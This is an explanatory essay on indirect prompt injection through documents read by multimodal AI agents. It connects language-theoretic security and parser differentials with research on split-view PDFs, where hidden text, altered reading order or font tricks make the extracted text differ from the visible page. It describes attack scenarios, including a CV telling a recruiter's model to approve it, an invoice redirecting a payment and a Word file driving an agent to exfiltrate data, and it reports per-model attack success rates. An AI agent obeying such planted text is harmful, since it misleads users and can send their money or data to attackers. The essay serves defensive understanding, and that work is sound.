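# Hidden instructions in documents and images read by multimodal AI agents

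## How an agent reads a file and why the file can give it orders

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or a program that runs code, and act on what the tools return. Many agents now run on multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, so a user can give an agent a contract, a scanned receipt or a spreadsheet and ask it to summarise the file or act on it.

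A user usually sees a file as a viewer program displays it, while the model receives the output of other software that processes the same file. The two versions can differ, so someone can plant text that the user doesn't see in the ordinary view but that the model treats as an order. This is one kind of prompt injection, the general name for text from an untrusted source that a model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV looks normal to the recruiter but contains a hidden line telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

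### From the inbox to the payment

Suppose a supplier emails a one-page invoice for $1,000 to a small firm. A clerk opens it, finds nothing odd, and asks the firm's agent to check the total and schedule the payment. The agent can read the mailbox, look up supplier records and send money from the firm's account.

First, the agent's mail tool fetches the attached invoice, or the clerk uploads it, and a server stores it as bytes. OpenAI's *File inputs*, a guide for developers, describes a common method in which a program uploads a file once, receives an identifier and uses that identifier in later requests. Google keeps such uploads for 48 hours. No software has interpreted the invoice yet, so any text an attacker has planted in it has had no effect.

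The ingestion pipeline, the software that turns a file into the text or images a model receives, then processes the invoice. It may run an extractor, which pulls out the text without displaying the file, or render the file, which means drawing each page as a picture, as a viewer program would, or it may do both. The invoice as the clerk saw it on the screen is the human view, and the pipeline's output is the model view.

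The application puts the model view into the model's context, which is the input the model uses to produce a reply. In OpenAI's examples, the file and the question about it are in the same user message. The context also contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, and the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent fetched the invoice from the mailbox itself, the contents arrive as tool output instead of as an attachment, but they still go into the same context.

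*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents follow. At each turn, the model writes either a message to the user or a tool call. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the context. The loop ends when the model writes a final message or reaches a limit on turns. For example, to make a payment, the model writes a request to use the payment tool, with an amount and an account number, and ordinary software carries it out. An attacker who can change what the model writes in that request can therefore redirect the money, unless something outside the model checks the request.

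### Extracted text and page images

Extracting a document's text is much faster than rendering its pages as images for a vision model to read. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026), a study of Office documents, a widely used extractor took 63 milliseconds per document, while drawing the document with two rendering engines and having a vision model read the images took about 12 seconds. The gap grows with length because every extra page adds another image. Extracted text also keeps the structure of tables and sheets, and software can split it into pieces and index it for search.

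Vendors usually bill by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and pictures also use tokens. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a guide for Claude developers, estimates that a three-page PDF on Amazon's hosting service uses about 1,000 tokens as text alone and about 7,000 as text plus page images. Text is not always so clearly cheaper. Google counts a page as 258 tokens and, for its Gemini 3 models, does not charge for the text it extracts from a PDF.

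Despite their cost, page images preserve information that plain text loses, such as charts, stamps and the layout of a form, and a scanned page may contain no text to extract. Vendors have compromised by treating file types differently. For PDFs, the developer services of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give the model both page images and extracted text. For Word files, OpenAI supplies only text, and Google treats anything other than a PDF as plain text. For spreadsheets, OpenAI parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. If the supplier had sent the invoice as a Word file, neither OpenAI's nor Google's service would have given the model an image of the page.

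The model still receives the extracted text when page images are added. Developers using OpenAI's service can set the level of detail for page images, but this setting does not affect the text. So if a PDF invoice contains text that the clerk cannot see and the extractor picks it up, the model receives that text along with a page image that does not show it.

A file's length can also change the route by which it reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the Claude app analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, inferred a similar switch in the web version of Google's Gemini. They built 25 kinds of test PDF in which the extracted text differs from the visible page. None misled Gemini at 1, 40 or 80 pages, as expected if the service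 was reading pictures, but 21 did at 120 pages. The service gave the user no sign of the change. Our clerk's one-page invoice and the same invoice at the back of a long statement could therefore reach the model by different routes, without the clerk being able to tell.

Agents that write code make the route even harder to predict, because they pick their own tools for opening a file. Li found that such an agent could take a different route through the same document from one run to the next. Most of the extractors these agents choose from were not built to reproduce what a person sees. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), another study of Office files, calls these extractors partial parsers because they flatten a document for speed, portability or coverage of the text, and skip much of the work an office program does before it displays anything.

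### One sequence for instructions and data

This matters because the model has no reliable way to treat the contents of a file purely as material to work on. The clerk's request, the developer's instructions and the text of the invoice all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that every token passes through the same attention mechanism, the part of the model that lets each position in the sequence draw on others. David C writes that inside the model there is only ever the "next token".

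Applications label which parts of the sequence come from the developer, the user or a tool, and vendors train models to respect these labels. This helps, but as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly notes, the labels are not a hard security boundary. They are part of the model's input, and the model has only learned to give them weight.

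Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this observation into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "pay" gets the same embedding whether the clerk typed it or the invoice contains it. Now imagine a detector that looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, where both are equally likely. The lowest error rate that any such detector can reach is

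P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap at all leaves some error. Their next step is that attention mixes the untrusted text into the very computation that chooses a tool call. Since no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding the same content, they conclude that nothing inside the shared machinery can guarantee that the encoding of untrusted text will never sway such a choice.

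The overlap is obvious for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it without proof for the later layers, where the model has already combined each word with its surroundings and where a detector would look. The theorem also concerns guarantees, and a defence without one can still be very good. With a TV of 0.999, for example, the formula gives an error of one in two thousand. I think the most useful part of the result is the list of designs to which it does not apply: models with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, models whose attention physically cannot carry untrusted text into control decisions, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow.

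Security researchers noticed the practical problem well before anyone tried to prove it. By the account of Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. In the direct form, the attacker types the offending text to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves the text in something that the model will later read on another person's behalf. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the visitor, could steer the chat assistant in Microsoft's Bing, and they listed emails and images among the other possible carriers. A poisoned invoice is indirect injection in this sense, even when the clerk uploads it by hand. (Zhang and colleagues call that case direct, because the user supplies the document. What matters here is who wrote the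 text.)

### What an attack needs

Suppose the invoice does contain a hidden instruction to send the money to a different account. Three things must hold before the firm loses anything:

1. The planted text reaches the model.
2. The model follows it.
3. The agent has the power to do harm.

Researchers can measure whether text reaches the model without looking at the model's behaviour. Liu and Ming did so with Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on one's own computer, by inspecting the input that each program prepared for the model. Text that differed from the visible page appeared in that input in 16 of their 25 test cases with Ollama and 17 with LM Studio. They left open whether a model would obey an instruction that arrived this way, which is a separate question.

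Models differ widely in how often they obey instructions planted in a document. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and counted an attack as successful when the model issued a working call to the tool the attacker wanted. With a fixed set of attack texts, the success rate was 0% for GPT-5.5, 75% for GPT-5.4 mini and 100% for Grok 4.3. When the researchers supplied the same documents as pictures, the rate for GPT-5.4 mini fell to 0%, although the model correctly answered questions about their contents, so it had read them. A low score against fixed texts may understate the risk, because a real attacker can try again. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 17.9% against the fixed texts, but its worst-case rate rose to 98.2% under attacks adapted to it.

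The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on which tools the developer has connected to the agent. An agent that can only write summaries might give the clerk a wrong answer, whereas one with access to the payment tool can send the money. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls the tools. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park demonstrated the danger with a test agent that could run any code and reach the internet. The agent read a Word file, ran code that the file contained and sent private data to an outside server. The attack needed a specially written user request to set it off, so the demonstration is better evidence of what the tools can do than of how easily a file alone could trigger them.

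A file can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Li asked three models for the total due on an invoice whose stored amount was 1,000,000 but which an office program would display as $1,000. Given the extracted text, all three reported the larger figure in each of ten trials. They did what the user had asked but used the wrong number. The second condition was not needed, so training a model to ignore planted orders would not have helped.

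Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, can help identify which of the three conditions is a fault of input handling. It traces many software flaws to programs that act on input before fully recognising it, or that read the same input differently. Hidden text that reaches the model looks like a flaw of this kind. But an attacker could also print the instruction on the invoice in ordinary black type and hope that the clerk does not read the small print. A flawless pipeline would deliver that sentence faithfully, and the model might still obey it.

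## LangSec: treating input as a language to be recognised

Security researchers developed LangSec years before language models could read files. Some file formats and network protocols kept producing new security holes however often programmers repaired the software that read them. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) attributes this to their design, which makes programmers attempt, without noticing, problems that no program can solve in general. If the design is at fault, telling programmers to be more careful does little good.

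### Input as a program

Any program that reads a file chooses what to do based on the file's contents, doing one thing if the next character is a digit, for example, and another if it is a bracket. Whoever wrote the file therefore decides which parts of the program run, in what order and on what values. The LangSec Workshop (2026) describes input as a program and any software that processes it as an interpreter. On this view, opening a stranger's invoice is like running a stranger's code, and checking the invoice is the same kind of task as checking the code.

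Usually this is harmless, because the programmer has limited what a file can make the program do. Problems arise when a program acts on input that its author assumed could not occur. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, gives the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. One kind of message contained some text and its stated length, and the server had to send the text back. If the stated length was greater than the actual length, the message broke the rules of the protocol, but OpenSSL processed it anyway and also sent back whatever lay next to the text in the server's memory.

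A mistake like this puts the program into a state its designers never planned for, and further input can move it from one such state to another. LangSec researchers call this unintended computation, driven by crafted input, a weird machine. Momot and colleagues describe an exploit as a program the attacker writes in the input, using fragments of the victim's code as its instructions.

Programmers usually check their input, but often too late. In shotgun parsing, they scatter the checks through code that is already acting on the data. For example, an accounting program might read a file of invoices and enter each one in the books as it goes. If it finds at the fortieth invoice that the file is malformed and stops, 39 entries from a bad file are already in the books. *Language-theoretic Security*, the LangSec project's home page, describes such scattered checks as the program's de facto recogniser.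 No one can say exactly what this recogniser lets through, because it was never designed as a whole.

To estimate how much of this is avoidable, Momot and colleagues read the reports of all 47 vulnerabilities recorded by the maintainers of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that better input handling would have prevented 35. They attributed 13 of these mainly to shotgun parsing and 11 to software processing input that it should have rejected. Most of the remaining 12 involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. By their count, then, most of the library's flaws had little to do with cryptography. However, they advocate the method, and nobody rebuilt the library to test their judgements.

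### Languages and the machines that recognise them

In this theory a language is a set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that produces them. The set of all dates written like 2026-05-21 is a language, and so is the set of all valid PDFs. A recogniser is a program that decides whether an input belongs to a defined language before anything acts on it. (Computer scientists use the word more loosely, for a machine that may run forever on a string outside the language. They call a machine that always answers a decider, and a decider is what LangSec requires.)

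In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages into a hierarchy by the power of the grammar they need. Each level includes the simpler ones. The table splits his context-free level in two, as Sassaman and colleagues do, because the distinction matters for security.

| Level | A small example | What a machine needs to recognise it | Can a program always tell whether two grammars define the same language? |
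|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Any number of a's, then any number of b's: aab, abbb | A fixed amount of memory | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Some a's, then equally many b's: aabb | A stack | Yes |
| Context-free | Strings of a's and b's that read the same backwards: abba | A stack and the ability to guess | No |
| Context-sensitive | Equally many a's, b's and c's, in that order: aabbcc | Memory in proportion to the input | No |
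| Recursively enumerable | All computer programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory, and it may never answer | No |

For the regular example, a machine only has to remember whether it has seen a b yet. To recognise aabb, it must count the a's, and since there can be any number of them, a fixed amount of memory is not enough. It can instead put a token on a stack for each a and remove one for each b. Nothing in abba marks the middle, so a machine reading from left to right has to guess when to start removing tokens. In aabbcc, matching the b's uses up the count that the machine still needs for the c's. You can run a program to see whether it eventually stops, but if it is still running after a week, you still don't know whether it will. Lucas, Anantharaman and Smith point out in *Seventy Years of Parsing* that a format at that level has no checker that always gives a correct yes or no.

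Security suffers when a programmer uses a machine too weak for the language. HTML, the language of web pages, lets elements nest to any depth, and tracking the nesting takes a stack. Programmers often check HTML with regular expressions, search patterns that in their basic form describe only regular languages. The LangSec Workshop attributes much cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run code on other visitors' computers, to this mismatch.

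### Two programs, one record

A recogniser protects the program behind it, but most systems contain several programs that read the same data and may interpret it differently. Such a disagreement is called a parser differential, after the parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of its input.

Suppose an office stores its room bookings as short records, and one of them is:

name=Ada; room=12; room=14

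The program that prints the door signs keeps the first value it finds for each label, while the calendar program keeps the last. If Ada's record lists room 12 and then room 14, her name appears on the door of room 12 but the calendar shows her in room 14. Neither program has crashed, and if the office never wrote down what a repeated label means, neither has broken a rule. If the first program instead approved bookings and the second carried them out, anyone who could write a record could get one booking approved and a different one made.

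Sassaman and colleagues describe a real case of this. Web addresses often carry labelled values, but the standard does not specify what a server should do when a label occurs twice. Programmers handled repeated labels differently, and attackers used the differences to get past filters.

The best-known example in the founding papers concerns certificates, the signed files by which a website proves its identity to a browser. A certificate authority signs one after checking that the applicant controls the site it names. *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) examined how different programs read those names. An attacker could apply with a name consisting of a famous site's address, a special character and then a domain the attacker owned. The authority's software read the whole name, which ended in the attacker's domain, and signed the certificate. Some browsers treated the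 special character as the end of the name, so they read only the famous address and accepted the genuine signature as proof of identity for a site the authority had never approved.

In the notation of Sassaman and colleagues, a sender encodes a message M as E(M) and a receiver decodes it with D. The two understand each other if D(E(M)) = M, and an attacker looks for messages where

D(E(M)) ≠ M

and where the receiver then does something the sender did not intend. To find such messages, the researchers gave the same input to two programs, drew the structure that each had found in it as a tree, and listed every place where the trees differed. Momot and colleagues count more than 20 differences between certificate libraries that the 2009 study demonstrated. The main companies affected had fixed most of the problems before the researchers presented them that summer, according to Sassaman (2011),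 in *Interesting fun with Verisign and X.509 by Kaminsky, Patterson, Sassaman*, a mailing-list message. He thought the method mattered more than the findings, and that many such problems were still waiting.

Momot and colleagues describe a group of flaws in Android in which the program that checked an app's signature and the program that installed the app read the same package differently, so an attacker could install something other than what had been verified. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple's iOS used at least four parsers for one kind of file, and that three of them disagreed about which parts were comments to ignore. An app could use the disagreement to grant itself permissions.

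The hidden text in the clerk's invoice exploits the same kind of gap, here between the viewer program and the extractor. This gap is an extraction divergence, a parser differential in which the extracted text differs from what a person sees.

### Checking agreement in advance

Before connecting two parsers, it would be useful to prove that they will never disagree, and this is possible for regular languages. If two machines with fixed memory, one with 5 possible states and the other with 7, read the same string, the pair is always in one of at most 5 × 7 = 35 combinations of states. If one machine accepts some string that the other rejects, they must also disagree on a string of fewer than 35 symbols. This is because any longer string puts the pair in the same combination twice, and the symbols read between those two points can be removed without changing the result. A program can therefore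 test every string of fewer than 35 symbols, and if the machines agree on all of them, they agree on every string.

A stack can grow without limit, so this argument fails for context-free languages. But Géraud Sénizergues proved in a 2001 paper that an algorithm can always answer the question when the machines have at most one possible move at each step.

When stack machines may guess, they can recognise any context-free language, and no program can tell for every pair of context-free grammars whether both define the same language. The proof starts with any computer program and the complete log of a run that ends. One can construct a context-free grammar for all the strings that are not such a log, because a single error disqualifies a string, and a stack machine can guess where the error is and check it. If the program never stops, no valid log exists, so this grammar produces every possible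 string. Anyone who could always tell whether two context-free grammars define the same language could compare this one with a grammar for all strings and find out whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work shows that no general method can do that.

Undecidability means that no method can determine for every pair of parsers whether they are equivalent. Researchers may still be able to settle the question for a particular pair, or find many of the differences by testing, as the certificate researchers did. Sassaman and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that such problems have no "80/20" engineering approximation, meaning one that gets most of the benefit for little of the effort. Lucas and colleagues also note that most practical formats are technically finite, because their length fields have a maximum. In principle, one could then compare two parsers on every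 possible file, although a table of the results would have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

Two parsers may also interpret an input differently even when they are proven to accept the same inputs. The door-sign program and the calendar accept exactly the same records, which form a regular language, but they differ in how they interpret them. Lucas and colleagues distinguish whether two grammars accept the same inputs from the stricter question of whether they also assign the same structure to each input. Even the stricter test would miss the disagreement if both programs found two room values and then chose different ones. The office needs a complete specification that either forbids repeated labels or states which value to use.

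### What LangSec prescribes

The advice starts with the design of the format. Sassaman and colleagues argue that computing power is a privilege like any other, and that a designer should grant the sender of an input as little of it as possible. An input language should be as simple as its job allows, and its parser should be no more powerful than the language requires. Momot and colleagues set the limit at deterministic context-free, the most powerful level in the table at which a program can always determine whether two grammars define the same language. For designers who have never studied formal languages, they offer the rule of thumb that an element's validity may depend on the elements that contain it, but not on anything elsewhere in the document.

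The program should then recognise the whole input before it does anything with it. The recogniser should be a separate piece of code, preferably one that a tool generates from the grammar, and it should reject anything outside the language. The accounting program would thus read all its invoices, reject the file because of the fortieth, and enter none of them. Momot and colleagues would leave some checks, such as checksums and digital signatures, until after the parser has accepted the message, because including them would complicate the grammar for little gain.

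Finally, programs that exchange data must read it the same way. The simplest solution is to give them the same parser, which was part of the fix for the Android flaws. Where that is impossible, developers can at least generate both parsers from one grammar.

This last requirement counts against the common shortcut of putting a scanner in front of a weak program instead of fixing it. The scanner helps only if it reads the input the same way the program does. Applegate and Kellas studied pickle, a Python file format that people often use to save machine-learning models even though a malicious pickle file can run code. They generated files, compared how Python's three built-in pickle readers handled them, and found 14 new discrepancies, according to the LangSec Workshop's *Abstracts* (2026). Four of these could let a malicious file get past security scanners like those on Hugging Face, a popular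 site for sharing models.

### The case against tolerance

LangSec's requirement that programs reject malformed input conflicts with a long-standing practice in internet engineering. Jon Postel, who wrote many of the internet's early specifications, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and "liberal in what you accept from others". The advice helped thousands of independently written programs work together. It also encouraged programmers to write parsers that assign a plausible meaning to a malformed message, and two such parsers are likely to interpret the same message differently.

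*A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) argues that programmers misread Postel. His 1980 specification told them to accept technical errors only "where the meaning is still clear", and whether a damaged message is clear depends on what other messages it could be mistaken for. A program can safely tolerate an unknown error code in a fixed-length field, because it can still tell where the other fields are. But if a number giving the length of the next field is wrong, the program may misread the rest of the message. The paper proposes a replacement, "Be definite about what you accept."

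Momot and colleagues blame the popularity of PDF and Flash files among attackers on software that silently repairs faulty ones. When file viewers routinely accept faulty files, a security checker cannot tell a harmless defect from a deliberate one. If a company has to support a customer whose software produces such files, Momot and colleagues would prefer that it add the fault to the specification, where others can examine it, rather than let each parser handle it differently.

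Vendors can object that a viewer will lose users if it refuses files that its competitors open, and that most of the people affected will have harmless files. The LangSec argument shows that accepting malformed files creates security risks, but it gives no single vendor a reason to be the first to refuse them.

### Formats already in use

The larger practical difficulty is that most of the world's files are in formats that break LangSec's rules. Lucas and colleagues placed eleven common formats and protocols in the hierarchy. Web addresses are regular, and JSON, which programs use to exchange data, is context-free. PNG images, ZIP archives and PDFs all require more than a context-free grammar. One reason is that binary formats make heavy use of length fields, which are numbers giving the amount of data that follows. A context-free grammar cannot describe a language in which a number of any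 size is followed by that many letters, so that 3aaa and 6aaaaaa are valid but 2aaa is not.

Researchers disagree about which formats stay within the deterministic context-free limit. Momot and colleagues recommend Protocol Buffers, a data format from Google, as one that developers can keep within it, but Lucas and colleagues put the format outside the context-free languages altogether. For PDF, the answer depends on what "valid" means. A PDF can contain JavaScript, and a program can check whether the code is grammatical, but whether it will run without error is undecidable.

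Nobody is going to replace PDF with a format that a stack machine can read. The LangSec Workshop accounts for this in its description of the field, which includes filtering old formats down to safe subsets. The recogniser then accepts only files that avoid the dangerous features, so it also rejects some legitimate files.

Developers have been slow to adopt even the advice that needs no new format. Ali and colleagues, who work in the field, admit that few have adopted it as far as they know, and that nobody has studied whether the tools are usable. Speed is another obstacle. According to the abstract of a paper from the 2026 workshop, full validation at every boundary between functions adds overhead "that deters adoption".

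Correct recognition also has limits. In 2020, a photograph made some Android phones restart endlessly when their owners used it as wallpaper. Ali and colleagues explain that the file was valid, but converting its colours produced a value that the phone's software could not handle. A recogniser for the image format would have accepted the file, because the mistake was assuming that the software could handle every valid picture.

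Poll's *Secure input handling* applies LangSec more narrowly than the method's founders do. Poll recommends it for buggy parsing, where a program mishandles the input it was written to read. He considers database injection a different problem, which he calls unintended parsing. In these attacks, an application passes a user's text to a database, which correctly carries out a command that nobody meant it to receive. His remedy is to give data a type that records what language it is in and how far to trust it, so that untrusted text cannot reach the database as a command. Momot and colleagues classify many of the same attacks as shotgun parsing. Poll's distinction is more useful for hidden instructions, because a model that obeys a planted sentence has usually read it correctly.

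### What LangSec researchers have said about AI

LangSec researchers came to language models late, and mostly by way of what the models write. Von Hippel and Miyazono, in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, a paper and talk for the 2025 workshop, knew of only one earlier study of language models from a LangSec perspective. Their concern is with structured outputs, where a developer asks the model to answer in a fixed format that other software will parse, and with tool calls. In traffic at Maitai, a company that routes requests to models for its customers, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% tool calls. (The slides for the talk turn these into shares of "AI products", which the data do not support.)

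They argue that developers are repeating old mistakes. Teams write parsers for model output piecemeal as users ask for features, and run them without isolating them from the rest of the application. An attacker who can influence the model through its input may get it to write something that exploits a flaw in the parser. Tools add a further danger, because attacks that have worked against databases and browsers for decades still work when a model delivers them. In one example, an application runs any database command the model writes, instead of accepting only commands from a small, safe subset of the database language.

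Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend such safe sublanguages, along with verified parsers, isolation for custom parsers and a language for stating rules that tool calls must obey. One such rule might be that a database tool never deletes anything. These measures are practical, but they are better at checking the form of a request than its purpose. In the invoice example, a recogniser could require every payment request to contain a valid amount and account number, but a request to pay the attacker would meet that requirement. To stop the payment, the firm would need a rule about which accounts the agent may pay, and someone would have to maintain the list of approved accounts.

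The paper only briefly discusses documents and other files that people read. It cites an attack in which invisible characters in a configuration file led AI coding assistants to write malicious code, and calls this a classic language-theoretic vulnerability because the human and the machine interpreted the file differently. This is the closest the paper comes to discussing hidden instructions. Its explanation treats the person reading the file as one of the two parsers, although nobody can write a grammar for what a person will notice.

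The organisers of the May 2026 workshop asked a panel, "Can AI help LangSec? Can LangSec help AI?" They also asked what might connect the two fields with weird machines. The panel's title, "LangSec and AI for formal methods", suggests a focus on using models to write specifications and proofs. None of the six papers listed in the LangSec Workshop abstracts deals with documents that both people and models read.

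One of the six does concern agents. O'Connor designed CBCL, a language in which agents can send one another messages and define new vocabulary as they go, while every message stays deterministic context-free. A proof checker has verified that the definitions of new vocabulary obey three safety rules, one of which prevents unlimited expansion. Here the designer controls both ends of the channel and can choose the grammar, but a firm that receives invoices has to accept the formats its suppliers use, and most suppliers use PDF.

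## PDFs: the page a person sees and the text a model receives

A PDF consists mostly of drawing commands. A typical command has the viewer program draw character number 52 from a particular font at a particular spot on the page. The number only has to select the right shape, so it doesn't have to follow any standard code for letters, and the viewer can draw the page without identifying the letters on it.

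Searching or copying text requires the letters, so a PDF can carry a separate table that gives the letter for each character number, and it can attach replacement text to part of the page. If the table is missing, an extractor infers the letters from other clues in the font, and different extractors use different rules. Liu and Ming describe two independent paths through the file, one for drawing the page and one for recovering its text.

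The separation has good uses. Fonts often number their characters in their own way, and without the table a search for "invoice" might find nothing. One printed shape can stand for two letters, as when a typesetter joins an f to an i. Screen readers, which read documents aloud to blind people, use replacement text where they cannot interpret the drawn characters. Many scanned documents also contain invisible text over the picture of the page to make the scan searchable, so invisible text does not prove that a document is malicious.

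The PDF standard does not require the page a person sees to match the text a model receives. Liu and Ming do not call this a defect, since the format is older than the practice of feeding documents to language models. But people who overlooked the mismatch have long revealed text they meant to hide. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) recounts a case from 2005, when the multinational force in Iraq published a PDF report on a shooting near Baghdad airport in which an Italian officer died. The classified passages were obscured, but readers recovered them by copying and pasting.

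### Masked text before language models

Other software relied on extracted text long before language models did. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) made PDFs in which a person saw one text and an extractor received another, and used them to mislead three kinds of service. Some academic conferences assign papers to reviewers automatically by comparing texts, and an author could use such a PDF to steer a paper to a friendly reviewer. The method also defeated the plagiarism checker Turnitin, where the researchers aimed for a small similarity score instead of zero so that the result would look natural. They also got Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo to list documents under words that did not appear on the page.

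These services could have rendered each page as an image and extracted the text with optical character recognition (OCR). They avoided this because it takes more computation, and many ingestion pipelines still avoid it for the same reason.

The 2017 services matched and counted words. A language model uses the extracted text to write fluent sentences, which the user takes as a description of the document. An agent may also act on the text.

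### Twenty-five gaps

Liu and Ming call a document with two such readings a split-view PDF, and they searched systematically for ways to produce one. They had a language model search a machine-readable version of the PDF standard for places where two programs might reasonably differ. They then generated test files and ran them through several open-source PDF programs, much as the certificate researchers of 2009 had given the same certificate to different libraries. Of 532 groups of test files, 154 produced some difference between programs, and 72 produced a difference in the extracted text. After merging the many that had the same cause and discarding those that did not give a stable visible page, Liu and Ming had 25 distinct mismatches between the visible page and the extracted text. Of these, 14 had no counterpart in the earlier work they surveyed.

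They sort the gaps into four families:

- **Semantic overrides (3 gaps).** The page shows one wording, while the file declares a different wording to be its text. Everything on the page is visible.
- **Hidden semantic injection (11 gaps).** The file contains words that a person cannot see on the page, for instance because they have the same colour as the background or lie underneath something else. The extractor collects them anyway.
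- **Reading-order splits (3 gaps).** The file stores the visible words in a different order from the one in which a person reads them, so a figure can end up next to the wrong label.
- **Font-decoding splits (8 gaps).** The file lacks some information about a font. The viewer still draws the right shapes, but extractors fill in what is missing by different rules, and some return the wrong characters.

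Public discussion of hidden instructions mostly concerns white text on a white page, a form of hidden semantic injection. A filter that looks for invisible words would miss the other 14 gaps, which involve none.

Liu and Ming ran 25 test files, one per gap, through 16 PDF processing stacks (programs or chains of programs that turn a PDF into text). Ten of the stacks can also draw the page, so the researchers compared each one's text with its own picture. All ten produced text that contradicted the picture on some files. This happened on nine files with Adobe Acrobat and on 22 with PDFium, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. Acrobat also failed to export any text from several of the font files, which the researchers did not count as a contradiction. The other six stacks, which supply text to other software, each let through between 10 and 20 gaps.

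Giving both programs the same parser, LangSec's simplest remedy for a parser differential, would not have helped these ten, because a single program already did both jobs and read different parts of the file for each.

### False claims in seven services

A gap matters to a user only if the wrong text changes what the model writes. To test this, Liu and Ming made one-page documents for all 25 gaps and submitted them to seven commercial services with ordinary requests, such as to summarise a news article or give the value of a field. The planted strings were false claims, not commands. One document might give the model an extra paragraph of news that was not on the page, and another might give it a different answer to the question. For summaries, they counted a success only if the model reported the false claim as part of the document, not if it merely warned about hidden text.

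The table gives the number of gaps, out of 25, that worked at least once. Qwen's two figures come from different models.

| Service | Through the developer interface | Through web chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 |
| Qwen | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

The threshold for the developer interfaces was low, at one success in ten attempts, but few results depended on it because a gap usually worked on a given service either nearly every time or never. Across the two kinds of task, 169 combinations of gap and service succeeded at least once, and 161 of them succeeded at least eight times out of ten.

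As a control, the researchers removed the planted discrepancy from every document and left the visible page and the request unchanged. They ran each of the 36 pairings of gap and task five times on each of the seven services, for a total of 1,260 runs. None produced the false claim. So the models had not guessed or made up the claims, and the scoring had not flagged answers that didn't contain them.

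Exposure depended more on the ingestion pipeline than on the model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in ability, yet all three were exposed to the same 15 gaps. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure. GPT-5.5 was exposed to 18 through OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell whether this drop from 21 came from a change in the model or the pipeline, but the pipeline is more likely. The three gaps that no longer worked all hide text by its position or size, and the same three had failed with GPT-5.4 on Azure.

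The results also suggest that a model may not notice a discrepancy even if it receives both versions of a page. The developer services for GPT, Claude and Gemini supply both, so these models probably had an accurate picture of the page and repeated the false claim anyway.

Each pipeline also has its own pattern of failures. Liu and Ming told all 16 stacks apart with just four test pages, and an auditor could use such pages to learn what kind of text a closed service gives its model.

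### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming define what a trustworthy extraction would be. Let V(D) be the set of claims that a person sees in a document D, and X(D) the set of claims in the extracted text. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the result of the user's task. They ask for two properties:

Soundness: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.

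Completeness: X(D) omits no material claim in V(D).

Suppose a contract's only sentence is "The tenant may keep one dog and must repaint the flat before leaving." V(D) then contains two claims, the permission to keep one dog and the duty to repaint before leaving.

| Extracted text | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence, broken over three lines | Yes | Yes |
| The same sentence, with an added duty to replace the carpets | No | Yes |
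| "The tenant may keep one dog." | Yes | No |
| "The tenant may keep no dog and must repaint the flat before leaving." | No | No |

The last version fails twice because it both adds a claim that contradicts the page and loses the permission to keep a dog.

Whether a difference is material depends on what the user asks. If a tenant only wants to know about pets, the shortened version in the third row gives the right answer. But a pipeline often extracts the text once, and the application reuses it for later questions. Developers can't predict at extraction which omissions will matter, so a cautious developer has to treat almost any change of wording as material.

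The pipeline can't require the two texts to be identical either, because a photo description for blind readers is a legitimate addition to what the page shows. Liu and Ming say the pipeline must determine which differences are legitimate and block the rest, and someone has to write the rules for that.

V(D) is also hard to determine because it depends on a human reader. For their tests, Liu and Ming rendered every document with ten programs, inspected the results by hand, and kept a document only if the false claim was invisible in all ten. No pipeline can repeat this procedure for each upload.

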